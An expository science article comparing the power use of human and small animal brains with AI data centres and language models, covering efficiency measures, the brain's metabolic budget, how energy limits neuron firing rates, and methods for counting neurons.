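# Energy Use and Neuron Count in Brains and Artificial Neural Networks, and What Small Nervous Systems Can Do

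## The quantities being compared

Brains and artificial neural networks use vastly different amounts of energy to do things that people call intelligent. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is based on satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that the computing hardware at the largest AI data centre now running, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much as roughly 52 million human brains. Brains far smaller than the human one also do surprising things. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, have brains that would fit on a pinhead, yet they can choose the path that leads to prey they no longer see, as Cross, Carvell and colleagues report in *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020).

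A fair comparison of the efficiency of nerve tissue and silicon needs an amount of energy, the amount of work done with it, and a statement of what the energy figure includes. The figures above cannot establish that nerve tissue is millions of times more efficient, because a data centre may serve many people at once and perform tasks, such as writing essays, that a spider does not.

### Power and energy

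Power is the rate at which something uses energy. The watt is the unit of power, the joule is the unit of energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the watt-hour (Wh), the energy that one watt delivers in an hour. A 40-watt light bulb, for example, uses 200 Wh in five hours (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *Measuring electricity*).

A brain running at 20 watts uses 1.73 million joules (1.73 MJ) in a day (86,400 seconds). That is 0.48 kilowatt-hours, enough to light the 40-watt bulb for twelve hours, or about 413 kilocalories (the "calories" on a food label), by the conversion factors of NIST, the US standards agency. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a similar figure for an adult brain, 415 kilocalories a day.

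Whether 20 watts is efficient depends on how much work gets done and how long it takes. Suppose a job takes a person one minute and a 600-watt processor one second. The processor uses 600 joules and the person's brain uses 1,200. If the processor needs ten seconds instead, it uses 6,000 joules, five times as much as the brain. Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025) objects that the familiar contrast between a 20-watt brain and a chip that needs hundreds of watts ignores throughput, the amount of work each completes in a given time. The New Carlisle figure has the further weakness of being a capacity. As Epoch AI notes, a site need not run at full power all the time. It can also divide its machines among many jobs and users.

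The meaning of a "per watt" figure depends on its numerator. If the numerator is a rate, such as words per second, dividing by watts gives words per joule, because the seconds cancel. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) uses throughput per watt in this sense, as the inverse of energy per unit of work. If the numerator is a plain score, the seconds do not cancel, and the ratio does not account for speed.

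Measuring efficiency per watt or per joule can give very different results. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested language models small enough to run on a personal computer and computed their efficiency both ways. Accuracy per watt is the average share of questions a model gets right, divided by its average power. Accuracy per joule divides that share by power multiplied by the time an answer takes. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, while accuracy per joule, the better measure for the energy an answer uses, rose 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 to both. Better hardware contributed a factor of 1.7 to accuracy per watt but 5.9 to accuracy per joule, because the newer chips mainly reduced the time per answer.

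### Nerve cells, artificial neurons and arithmetic

A neuron is a nerve cell. It sends spikes, or action potentials, which are brief electrical pulses that travel along its fibre. It influences other neurons through contacts called synapses, and the arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. Signalling uses ATP, the molecule that carries usable chemical energy inside cells. Brain cells make ATP mostly from glucose and oxygen, so researchers can work out a brain's power from the glucose or oxygen it takes up.

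An artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Adjusting them is called training. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes one version for language. The weights start out random, the network receives text with some words masked, and the weights change until the network's guesses match the missing words. Running the trained network to get an answer is called inference. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

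A parameter is usually the strength of one connection, so its nearest counterpart in a brain is a synapse. A model's billions of parameters should therefore be compared with the human brain's synapses rather than its 86 billion neurons. Olin-Ammentorp uses a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the number of synapses.

Computer arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of computation and FLOP/s the rate, much as joules measure energy and watts the rate of using it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading language model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and one chatbot reply at around 10¹⁴.

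### Four ratios

"Intelligence per unit of energy" can mean at least four things: tasks per joule, operations per joule, ability per neuron, or ability per joule when the energy used for learning is included. Each requires different measurements, and a machine can do better than a brain on one but much worse on another.

Tasks per joule is the most practical measure. Calculating it requires a task with a clear criterion of success, along with the system's power draw, the time it takes and its success rate, since failed attempts use energy too. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) plots language models' benchmark scores against energy per attempt. In its results, energy per token varied three- to tenfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the configurations tested, enough to change which models look efficient, so the number of tokens a model writes is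 not a reliable stand-in for energy. The energy per answer also depends on batching, the practice of processing many users' requests together so that they share the energy used to fetch the parameters from memory. Animals are hard to compare with language models this way because there are few tasks that both a spider and a language model can attempt.

Operations per joule measures how much elementary activity a joule of energy supports, regardless of whether the task succeeds. On a chip, it can be found by counting arithmetic operations and metering power. For a brain, researchers must first decide what counts as an operation. The usual choice is the synaptic event, which writers liken to one multiplication in a network. The estimate then depends on the number of synapses, the average spike rate and the brain's power. Olin-Ammentorp estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, while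 *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion. The ranges do not overlap, and the highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Both assume about 20 watts, so they disagree only about how many operations a brain performs. For one kind of operation, erasing a bit of information, physics sets a minimum heat release at a given temperature, called the Landauer limit. Near room temperature, this limit would allow about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, far more than the operations per joule in any of these estimates.

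Ability per neuron does not measure energy use, but it is relevant because a brain's neurons use energy. Among some mammals, neuron count and brain energy use are closely linked. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) found that estimated glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. The sample included no insects or spiders. Calculating ability per neuron requires a neuron count, and nobody had actually counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain when Cross and colleagues wrote in 2020.

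It also requires a scale of ability that works across species, which is harder to find. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) formally defines a related ratio, power divided by a measure of intelligence over a stated time, but the definition depends on already having such a measure. Cross and colleagues doubt that any strict definition of intelligence will be widely accepted, and prefer to think of a continuum of flexible problem solving. An experiment can show that a spider solves a detour problem, but not that it has a thousandth of a person's ability.

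For machines, the divisor is usually the number of parameters, which can also be counted in more than one way. The language model Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 12.9 billion of them for any one token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sort models by the active count because it determines the power and time each answer takes, while the total determines how much memory the model occupies.

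Ability per joule including learning counts the energy a system uses to learn as well as the energy it uses to perform. For a language model, this means dividing the training energy among all the replies the model will ever give and adding each reply's share to the energy used to produce it. By Ostrovsky's round numbers, one training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. A model with a billion users reaches that total after giving each of them a thousand replies, but a model with few users never does. A stricter accounting would also include the experiments and abandoned models that precede the final run, which together take many times as much computing as the run itself.

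For a person, the energy used to acquire an ability includes the energy used over years of growing up and schooling. For *Portia*, it is less clear that there is any such energy to count. Each spider in the detour experiment met the apparatus once, with no training, and Cross and colleagues conclude that the ability is innate. One could count the energy used over the species' evolution, but nobody has measured it.

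### The system boundary

Every energy figure depends on the system boundary, which is the choice of what to include, such as the brain or the whole animal, the chip or the whole data centre. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, calculated how this choice affects the figure for Google's Gemini assistant. The median text prompt used 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips in the company's most efficient data centres. It used 0.24 Wh when they counted the whole fleet and added the ordinary processors and memory that support the chips, the machines on standby for surges in demand, and the cooling and power conversion. Part of that gap comes from including the less efficient data centres, since the chips alone used 0.14 Wh across the whole fleet. Even the higher figure excludes training, the external network and the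 user's own phone or laptop. They write that the lack of agreement on such choices has led to published estimates for similar tasks that differ by a factor of ten.

Other measurements have different boundaries. Saad-Falcon and colleagues metered only the AI chip or the graphics part of a laptop-class processor. Epoch AI's megawatt figures cover computing hardware but not cooling and other overheads, for which the group usually adds 20 to 40 percent at peak. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of the energy AI uses per task, labels each figure with its boundary and adjusts the estimates to make them comparable.

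The same choice of boundary arises with animals. The brain accounts for about 20 percent of the oxygen a resting person consumes, according to *Synapses*, so counting the whole body multiplies the energy figure by about five. For a mouse, *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives about 15 milliwatts for the brain and 200 to 600 for the whole animal, a factor of 13 to 40. Since the multiplier differs between species, changing the boundary can change which animal looks more efficient. Neither choice is obviously right. The brain needs a heart and lungs to work, which is a reason to count the whole body, but the usual data-centre figures leave out losses at the power stations that chips need. Olin-Ammentorp uses 20 watts for the brain when discussing speech and 100 watts for the body when discussing learning, reasoning that the whole body may take part in gathering what a person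 learns.

A meaningful comparison must also state its time horizon, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). This matters a great deal for brains, because a living brain never switches off. Demanding mental work uses only about 5 percent more energy than rest, according to an estimate by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). *The restless brain* puts the increase at often less than 5 percent. An hour of hard thinking therefore uses 20 Wh if the total includes everything the brain does in that hour, and about 1 Wh if it includes only the increase over rest. Olin-Ammentorp argues for the full amount because the brain's upkeep is not optional, and Google's inclusion of idle machines follows similar reasoning. The smaller amount is the energy a person would save by resting instead.

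## The human brain's energy budget

### Measuring the brain's power

The brain stores very little fuel, so the oxygen and glucose it takes from the blood over a few minutes are close to what it uses. Researchers calculate its oxygen uptake by multiplying blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between blood entering and leaving the brain.

The classic way to measure blood flow through the brain uses nitrous oxide. A volunteer breathes the gas through a mask for ten minutes while researchers draw blood from an artery and from the jugular vein, which carries blood away from the brain. The faster the blood flows, the sooner the gas level in the vein catches up with that in the artery. In *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) report that in eleven rested young men, each 100 grams of brain received an average of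 55 millilitres of blood a minute and used 3.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute. Every 100 millilitres of blood therefore gave up 6 millilitres of oxygen, about a third of what it carried.

BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* gives Sokoloff's later average of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute. At that rate, a 1,400-gram brain uses 49 millilitres a minute. Burning glucose releases about 20.9 joules for each millilitre of oxygen used, so the brain releases about 1,020 joules a minute, or 17 watts.

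The same calculation with glucose gives a higher answer. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* puts glucose uptake at 31 micromoles per 100 grams per minute, or 434 micromoles per minute for the whole brain. Each micromole releases about 2.8 joules if it burns completely, which comes to 20 watts. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a whole-brain figure of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute, which also comes to 20 watts.

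The two answers differ because the brain does not burn all its glucose. Burning one molecule of glucose completely takes six molecules of oxygen, so the 156 micromoles of oxygen that the brain uses are enough to burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles of glucose. Blazey, Snyder and colleagues (2018) explain in *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis* that the brain uses a fraction of its glucose outside the main oxygen-burning pathway even when it has plenty of oxygen. Twenty watts is the energy content of the glucose the brain takes in, and 17 watts is closer to the energy it gets from that glucose. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) use the lower figure in *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

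Blood samples give one number for the whole brain, but positron emission tomography (PET) shows where in the brain the glucose goes. Researchers inject a radioactive form of glucose, slightly altered so that it enters cells as ordinary glucose does but gets stuck after the first chemical step. This tracer builds up fastest in the tissue that uses the most glucose, and the scanner detects its radiation. A traditional scan gives a single total for the whole session, while a newer version can follow uptake from minute to minute. Neither version can show whether the cell goes on to burn the glucose with oxygen, because the tracer gets stuck before that stage.

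Published figures for the brain's power use range from about 12 to 25 watts. *The blood-brain barrier*, a review of the vessels that supply the brain, gives 15 to 20. Many of the other figures are calculated rather than measured, by taking a fifth of whatever energy use the writer assumes for the whole body. A fifth of 1,300 kilocalories a day is 12.6 watts, and a fifth of 2,500 is 24 watts. The second result is too high for most people because the one-fifth rule applies to a body at rest, while a day's food also fuels physical activity. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* gets 20 watts this way from a 100-watt body. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traced an even lower published figure, 10 watts, to the poet Paul Valéry. An expert on brain evolution told the magazine that this figure was in the right range, if a bit low, but it is only half to three-fifths of the measured values.

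Some of the variation is real. A newborn's 400-gram brain uses about 120 kilocalories a day, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That is about 6 watts, nearly the same per gram as in an adult. Energy use also depends on a person's state. Sokoloff and colleagues measured men at rest before an arithmetic test and found that their brains used 4.0 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, against 3.3 in the comparison group. For a 1,400-gram brain, that is 19.5 watts against 16. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, and the only obvious difference was that the men facing a test were nervous, so the researchers suspected that anxiety had raised their oxygen use.

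### What hard thinking adds

Mental arithmetic did not change the brain's average oxygen use in a study by Sokoloff and colleagues. They measured 13 men twice, once lying as relaxed as the procedure allowed and once doing sums in their heads. They left one man out of the averages because he could not solve even the easiest problem. During the sums, electrical recordings from the scalps of six of the men shifted to the fast, low-voltage rhythms that usually go with a busier brain.

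The researchers saw several possible explanations for this. Thinking might need no extra energy, or the brain might use the same supply more efficiently while thinking. Some areas might use more energy while others use less. Or the increase might be too small for a crude whole-brain measurement to detect.

Later scans support the last two explanations. During a task, glucose use rises in the regions the task engages and falls, relative to rest, in a group of regions called the default mode network. *The restless brain* reports that the first formal description of these decreases pooled nine PET studies of 134 people. In the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight, glucose use rises by about 50 percent when a person who was in darkness or had closed eyes sees a rich flickering display, according to studies that Lennie cites. But Jamadar and colleagues report that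 glucose use over the whole brain rises by only about 5 percent, or about 1 watt. That figure is rough, since the few whole-brain measurements during mental tasks range from no clear change to a rise of about 10 percent, but they give no sign that concentration doubles the brain's power use.

Making a task harder adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues describe a study combining PET with magnetic resonance imaging in which most of the change came when people went from resting to an easy version of the task, with only a minor further change when they moved to the hard version.

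Practice can also reduce the energy neurons use for a task, at least in mice. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, measured glucose inside the neurons of mice as the animals learned. The neurons used significantly less glucose per task after learning. In some experiments, glucose use fell without any change in overall calcium activity, a common proxy for how active neurons are.

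Thinking adds so little mainly because the brain is so active at rest. Part of the energy it uses at rest goes to upkeep. Neurons last for decades, but their proteins last only minutes to weeks, so neurons must constantly replace them. Much of the remainder goes to electrical activity that continues without any task. In *The restless brain*, the neurologist Marcus Raichle argues that this activity is useful, chiefly for interpreting and predicting events. His main example is vision, where he thinks the brain must supply most of what a person sees from its own activity. About 10 billion bits of information reach the retina each second, but only about a million leave it and about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. Fewer than 10 percent of the synapses in that layer carry signals from the eye.

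These numbers make it plausible that the resting brain is doing something useful, but they do not show how much of its energy goes to prediction rather than repair. Jamadar and colleagues cite modelling work suggesting that background activity also helps the brain start tasks quickly, although staying nearly silent between tasks would use less energy. If so, a quick answer that seems to use only an extra watt also depends on energy the brain used before the question arrived.

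The brain can't account for the thousands of extra calories that chess grandmasters are popularly said to burn each day during tournaments. If concentration adds 1 watt, the brain uses an extra 6 kilocalories over a seven-hour game. To use an extra 1,000 kilocalories, it would have to run at about 185 watts, nearly twice what the whole body uses at rest. Any large increase must therefore come from the rest of the body, but players are sitting down. Nervousness does affect the body somewhat. In the arithmetic experiment, the men's average pulse rose from 73 to 78 beats a minute and their blood pressure rose too, but these changes are small compared with those during exercise.

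The same numbers count against the idea that people feel tired after mental work because the brain has run low on energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, a 2024 review, describes the dispute over this idea. Researchers who doubt it point out that blood glucose stays stable during mental tasks. Their opponents reply that blood glucose is the wrong measure, because in animal experiments demanding tasks have lowered glucose in particular brain regions without changing it in the blood. Local shortages are therefore possible, but a drop in glucose is not the same as a lack of usable energy. *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment* (2026) describes mental work as putting extra demand on the local supply of ATP, not as having exhausted it. Mental fatigue is real, but the evidence does not show that a shortage of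 energy causes it.

### Where the energy goes inside the cell

Most of the brain's energy goes to moving ions, the electrically charged atoms dissolved in and around its cells. A resting neuron contains much less sodium and much more potassium than the fluid outside it, and it keeps a negative voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. Sodium constantly leaks in and potassium leaks out, and a membrane protein called the sodium-potassium pump moves them back. For each molecule of ATP it uses, the pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in (Karbowski, 2014, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). When researchers disable the pump with the drug ouabain, energy use falls by about half, according to work that Lennie cites.

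Each spike adds to the pumps' work. Channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, briefly reversing the voltage. Potassium then flows out and restores it. A single spike hardly changes the ion concentrations, but a long run of spikes would gradually even them out across the membrane if the pumps did not keep moving the ions back.

When the spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the end of the fibre and causes small packets called vesicles to release a chemical transmitter. In most synapses of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, this transmitter is glutamate. It crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron. Sodium flows in through these channels too, and the neuron has to pump it out. Nearby support cells called astrocytes take up the used glutamate, convert it and return it to the first neuron, which packs it into new vesicles. All these steps use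 ATP, as does housekeeping, which includes making proteins and fats and moving materials around the cell.

Researchers can't measure these processes separately in a working brain, so they estimate how many ions cross the membrane at each step, calculate the ATP needed to pump them back, and multiply by the number of cells, synapses and spikes. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, did this for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the estimate after new measurements of the spike. Both budgets are based on an average firing rate of four spikes per second per neuron.

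| Share of signalling energy in rodent cortex | Attwell and Laughlin | Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The largest share of the estimated energy budget moved from spikes to synapses after researchers lowered their estimate of how much sodium enters a neuron during each spike. The earlier figure came from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, where scientists first worked out the mechanism of the spike. In that fibre, the sodium and potassium channels are open together for much of the spike, so the sodium flowing in and the potassium flowing out largely cancel each other. As a result, about four times as much sodium enters as the voltage change requires. Attwell and Laughlin applied that factor of four to rodents, but measurements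 published in 2009 showed that the channels' open periods overlap far less in the main type of cortical neuron, where the factor is about 1.24.

The original estimate for all signalling was 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute, of which spikes used 14 and synaptic currents in the receiving neurons about 10. Replacing the factor of 4 with 1.24 cuts the estimate for spikes to a little over 4 and leaves the estimate for synaptic currents unchanged. The total falls to about 20, with synaptic currents now using half and spikes about a fifth. The synaptic share grew only because the estimate for spikes fell.

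The estimate of the synaptic share may still be too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* (2025) notes that the budgets may underestimate the energy used to recycle vesicles, since cutting off ATP production quickly impairs recycling. Even idle vesicles require energy, because they slowly leak protons that the cell has to replace.

Housekeeping is the least certain part of the budget. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates from 25 percent of total energy use, for rodent grey matter, to 50 percent, for the whole brain. Their budget for the cortex comes to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute if housekeeping takes 25 percent, and 41 if it takes 50 percent. Only the second figure falls within the 33 to 50 that researchers have measured in rats. Housekeeping may therefore account for the shortfall left by the lower estimate of the energy each spike uses. Raichle adds that such budgets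 omit much of the energy used by inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, and by support cells.

The split also differs between parts of the brain. In the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, Howarth and colleagues estimate that resting potentials take 54 percent of signalling energy and currents in the receiving neurons only 22 percent, because the cerebellum has a vast number of tiny granule cells with long, thin fibres. A Purkinje cell, one of the cerebellum's large output neurons, uses 62 times as much energy as a granule cell. But there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, so granule cells together use 67 percent of the signalling energy and Purkinje cells 15 percent. In white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect distant regions, signalling accounts for only 18 percent of ATP use and resting potentials for 58 percent,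 according to Jamadar and colleagues.

Estimates of how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling differ partly because they define signalling differently. Howarth and colleagues include the energy that maintains a neuron's resting potential, because the neuron cannot fire without that potential, while Jamadar and colleagues count this energy as upkeep.

### How energy limits the number of active neurons

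In the rodent budgets, researchers calculated energy use from a firing rate. Lennie did the reverse for people, using the energy available to the cortex to calculate how often its neurons can fire.

A spike uses more energy in a human cortex than in a rat's because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. Lennie estimates that the average human cortical neuron has 10 centimetres of fibre within the cortex and makes 17,500 synaptic contacts, about half of which respond to each spike. One spike and its effects use 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. The currents the spike sets off in receiving neurons account for 52 percent of that, and sending the spike along the fibre accounts for 33 percent.

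The human cortex has an area of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, so it weighs about 475 grams. It consumes 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and each glucose molecule yields 30 ATP molecules, so the whole cortex makes about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is 3 billion molecules per neuron per second, barely more than one spike uses.

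About half of this supply goes to functions other than pumping sodium and potassium, which leaves 1.5 billion molecules a second. Maintaining the resting potentials of the neuron and its share of the support cells takes nearly 1.2 billion more, leaving about 0.34 billion for the pumping that spikes require. Each spike requires 2.2 billion molecules for pumping (the rest of the energy it uses goes to releasing and recycling transmitter). Dividing 0.34 billion by 2.2 billion gives 0.16 spikes a second, or about one every six seconds.

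Neurons involved in a task fire much faster than the average of 0.16 spikes a second. Lennie counts ten spikes in a fifth of a second, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. If the average has to stay at 0.16, only 1 neuron in 312 can signal that strongly at once, even with all the others silent. This limit applies to each moment, and different neurons can be active as the task changes.

If neurons in the cortex averaged 1.6 spikes a second, the cortex would use more than twice its normal energy. At 1.8, it would use more than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body. Lennie argues that the brain must therefore direct its energy to the regions that need it, and that this explains both why blood flow changes from place to place during a task and why people can attend to only so much at once. The explanation of attention is more speculative because, as Lennie acknowledges,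 a cap on total activity does not by itself determine how many tasks a person can do at once.

The estimate of 0.16 spikes a second is rough because it depends on the difference between two large quantities, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If the pumps use 40 percent of the cortex's ATP instead of 50, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second, and if they use 60 percent, it rises to 0.30. When Lennie chose values that all favored a higher rate, the estimate rose to 0.94, which is still only enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to signal strongly.

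Lennie's estimate also predates the discovery that mammalian spikes use little energy. It takes the energy needed to send a spike from Attwell and Laughlin, whose figure includes the factor of 4 from squid axons. Replacing 4 with 1.24 reduces the ATP used for pumping per human spike from 2.2 billion to about 1.5 billion molecules. This raises the average firing rate that the energy budget allows to about 0.22 spikes a second, and the share of neurons that can be strongly active at once to about 1 in 225. The change is modest because the correction applies only to the spike itself, and synapses already accounted for most of the energy.

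A different method gives higher firing rates. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, fitted a model to the glucose use and synapse density of several mammals as they grew up and inferred an average of about one spike a second. The inferred rates were 0.02 to 1.1 spikes a second for the human frontal cortex and 1.3 for the human visual cortex. The average rate is thus uncertain by a factor of six or more, which makes any estimate of how many operations the brain performs per joule uncertain too. It is much more certain that only a few percent of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once, because even an average of one spike a second would allow only 1 neuron in 50 to fire at 50 spikes a second.

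Observations of the visual cortex also suggest that only a small share of neurons can fire strongly at once. Glucose use there is 50 percent higher during a flickering display than in darkness. Lennie calculated that this increase would support strong firing in between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons, depending on how much the neurons fire at rest. Sensory regions are among those that use the most energy in the cortex, so the share elsewhere is unlikely to be higher.

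### Communication and computation

Neurons communicate their results to other neurons through spikes, while much of the computation that combines inputs happens in the receiving neuron. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that communication in the human cortex uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Jamadar and colleagues, who cite the result as an upper figure, describe it as a comparison of long-range communication with computation in local circuits. They connect it to two features of the brain that would save energy, sparse spiking and mostly short connections.

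The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on which processes count as each. *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, a 2017 paper that models how neurons develop, counts spikes as communication and the upkeep and use of synapses as computation. Under that division, communication uses less energy than computation in the rodent budget of Howarth and colleagues, where spikes take 21 percent of signalling energy and currents in the receiving neurons take 50 percent. Counting the release and recycling of transmitter as communication raises its share only to 30 percent. A ratio of 35 to 1 therefore requires different estimates of how much energy synapses use, a different division of the budget, or both.

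Maintaining the resting potential is the largest use of energy that could be counted as either communication or computation. Long fibres need this energy even when they carry no spikes, and they exist to carry signals from place to place. Counting it as communication, and including the white matter, gives a much higher ratio of communication to computation than counting only the spikes. The figure of 35 is best read as the result of one way of dividing the energy between the two, and it does not contradict the finding that synapses use more energy than spikes. Computer chips have a similar imbalance that is easier to measure. Fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

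## Counting neurons and the cost of running them

Dividing a brain's power use by its number of neurons gives the average power use per neuron. Multiplying that average by another animal's neuron count gives a guess at the power use of a brain too small to measure directly. Both steps depend on neuron counts, which are estimates for most animals.

### Counting in slices

The traditional way to count neurons is to cut the brain into thin slices, stain them, count the cells in some of them under a microscope and scale up to the whole volume. Raw counts made this way are too high. *Scaling up cell-counting efforts in neuroscience through semi-automated methods* explains that large cells are more likely than small ones to appear in a slice, and that a single cell can appear in more than one.

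Suppose the slices are 20 micrometres thick and the cell nuclei are 10 micrometres tall. A nucleus shows up in a slice if its centre lies inside the slice or within 5 micrometres of either face, which is a band 30 micrometres deep. The observer therefore counts one and a half times as many nuclei as are centred in the slice. The usual correction multiplies the raw count by the slice's thickness divided by the sum of that thickness and the nuclei's height, which is two-thirds in this case. The accuracy of the corrected count depends on how accurately the height is estimated.

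Stereology, the modern form of the method, avoids the correction. Researchers cut thick slices and place small imaginary boxes in them at regular intervals. They then focus down through each box and count a nucleus only at the depth where it first comes into focus. Many researchers consider this the gold standard for counting cells in brain tissue, according to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*.

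Stereological estimates can still be inaccurate. Cell density varies across the brain, so a sample from one region can't represent another. Two observers may disagree about which cells are neurons. Preserving the tissue shrinks it, often by an unknown amount. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a review of more than 100 studies that used various methods, found that the standard deviation of estimates for the same cell type and region was commonly more than half the average.

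### Dissolving the brain

The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, gets rid of uneven density by destroying the tissue. Researchers grind a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They stir the nuclei into an even suspension of known volume, then add a dye that sticks to DNA and an antibody that marks a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. Then they count the nuclei in a small sample of the liquid. If one ten-thousandth of the liquid holds 500 nuclei and half of them carry the marker, the piece had 5 million cells, including 2.5 million neurons.

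The method doesn't show where in the piece the cells were. It also miscounts if nuclei break, clump together or get lost during dissection, or if the marker fails. The usual marker for mammals is a protein called NeuN. Some types of neuron lack it, including the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, though these are too few to change the total much.

Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, adapted the method to insects. They stained the brains before grinding them, because brains that small are easy to lose during the repeated washing. When they ground one fruit fly brain at a time, the standard deviation of their counts was 25 percent of the average. Pooling three brains in each tube cut it to 8 percent. They arrived at 199,380 neurons for the fruit fly and between about 218,000 and 226,000 for three species of mosquito.

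Pooling makes the results more repeatable but doesn't correct an error that affects every tube the same way. Complete maps of the fly's nervous system suggest there is such an error.

### Mapping every cell

A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in all or part of a nervous system, so it also provides a neuron count. Researchers image the tissue layer by layer with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one image to the next. Janelia, the American research campus behind several fly maps, uses an ion beam to remove the tissue in very thin layers and software to do the first tracing. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons* reports that the map of the fruit fly larva's brain took 12 years.

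These maps still contain errors where tissue is damaged or a thin fibre fades out, and each usually describes a single animal, so it can't show how much individuals differ. But few methods count cell bodies more accurately. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, by Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), gives 139,255 neurons for an adult female fly. Raji and Potter's figure is 43 percent higher. A later map covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at 166,000 neurons, so the brain and cord together have fewer than Raji and Potter counted in the brain alone. Raji and Potter found no significant difference between the sexes that could explain the gap. Most likely, dissolving the brain, at least as they did it, overcounts neurons in flies.

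Counting nuclei can badly underestimate the number of neurons, as it does in the tiny parasitic wasp *Megaphragma*. In *The smallest insects evolve anucleate neurons* (2012), Alexey Polilov reported about 7,400 nuclei in the central nervous system of the pupa but only 339 to 372 in the adult. Most of the neurons lose their nuclei and cell bodies shortly before the wasp emerges, but keep working. Dissolving an adult's brain and counting the nuclei would therefore miss about 95 percent of its neurons.

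| Animal | Neurons | What the count covers | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system | Tracing in electron microscope images | White and colleagues |
| Fruit fly larva | 3,016 | Brain | Connectome | Live Science |
| *Megaphragma* wasp | about 7,400 | Central nervous system | Nuclei in slices of pupae | Polilov |
| Fruit fly, female | 139,255 | Brain | Connectome | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
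| Fruit fly, both sexes | 199,380 | Brain | Isotropic fractionator | Raji and Potter |
| Fruit fly, male | about 166,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Connectome | Live Science |
| Honeybee | about 613,000 | Brain | Isotropic fractionator | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Honeybee | about 960,000 | Brain | Slices | Witthöft |
| Mouse | 71 million | Brain | Isotropic fractionator | Herculano-Houzel |
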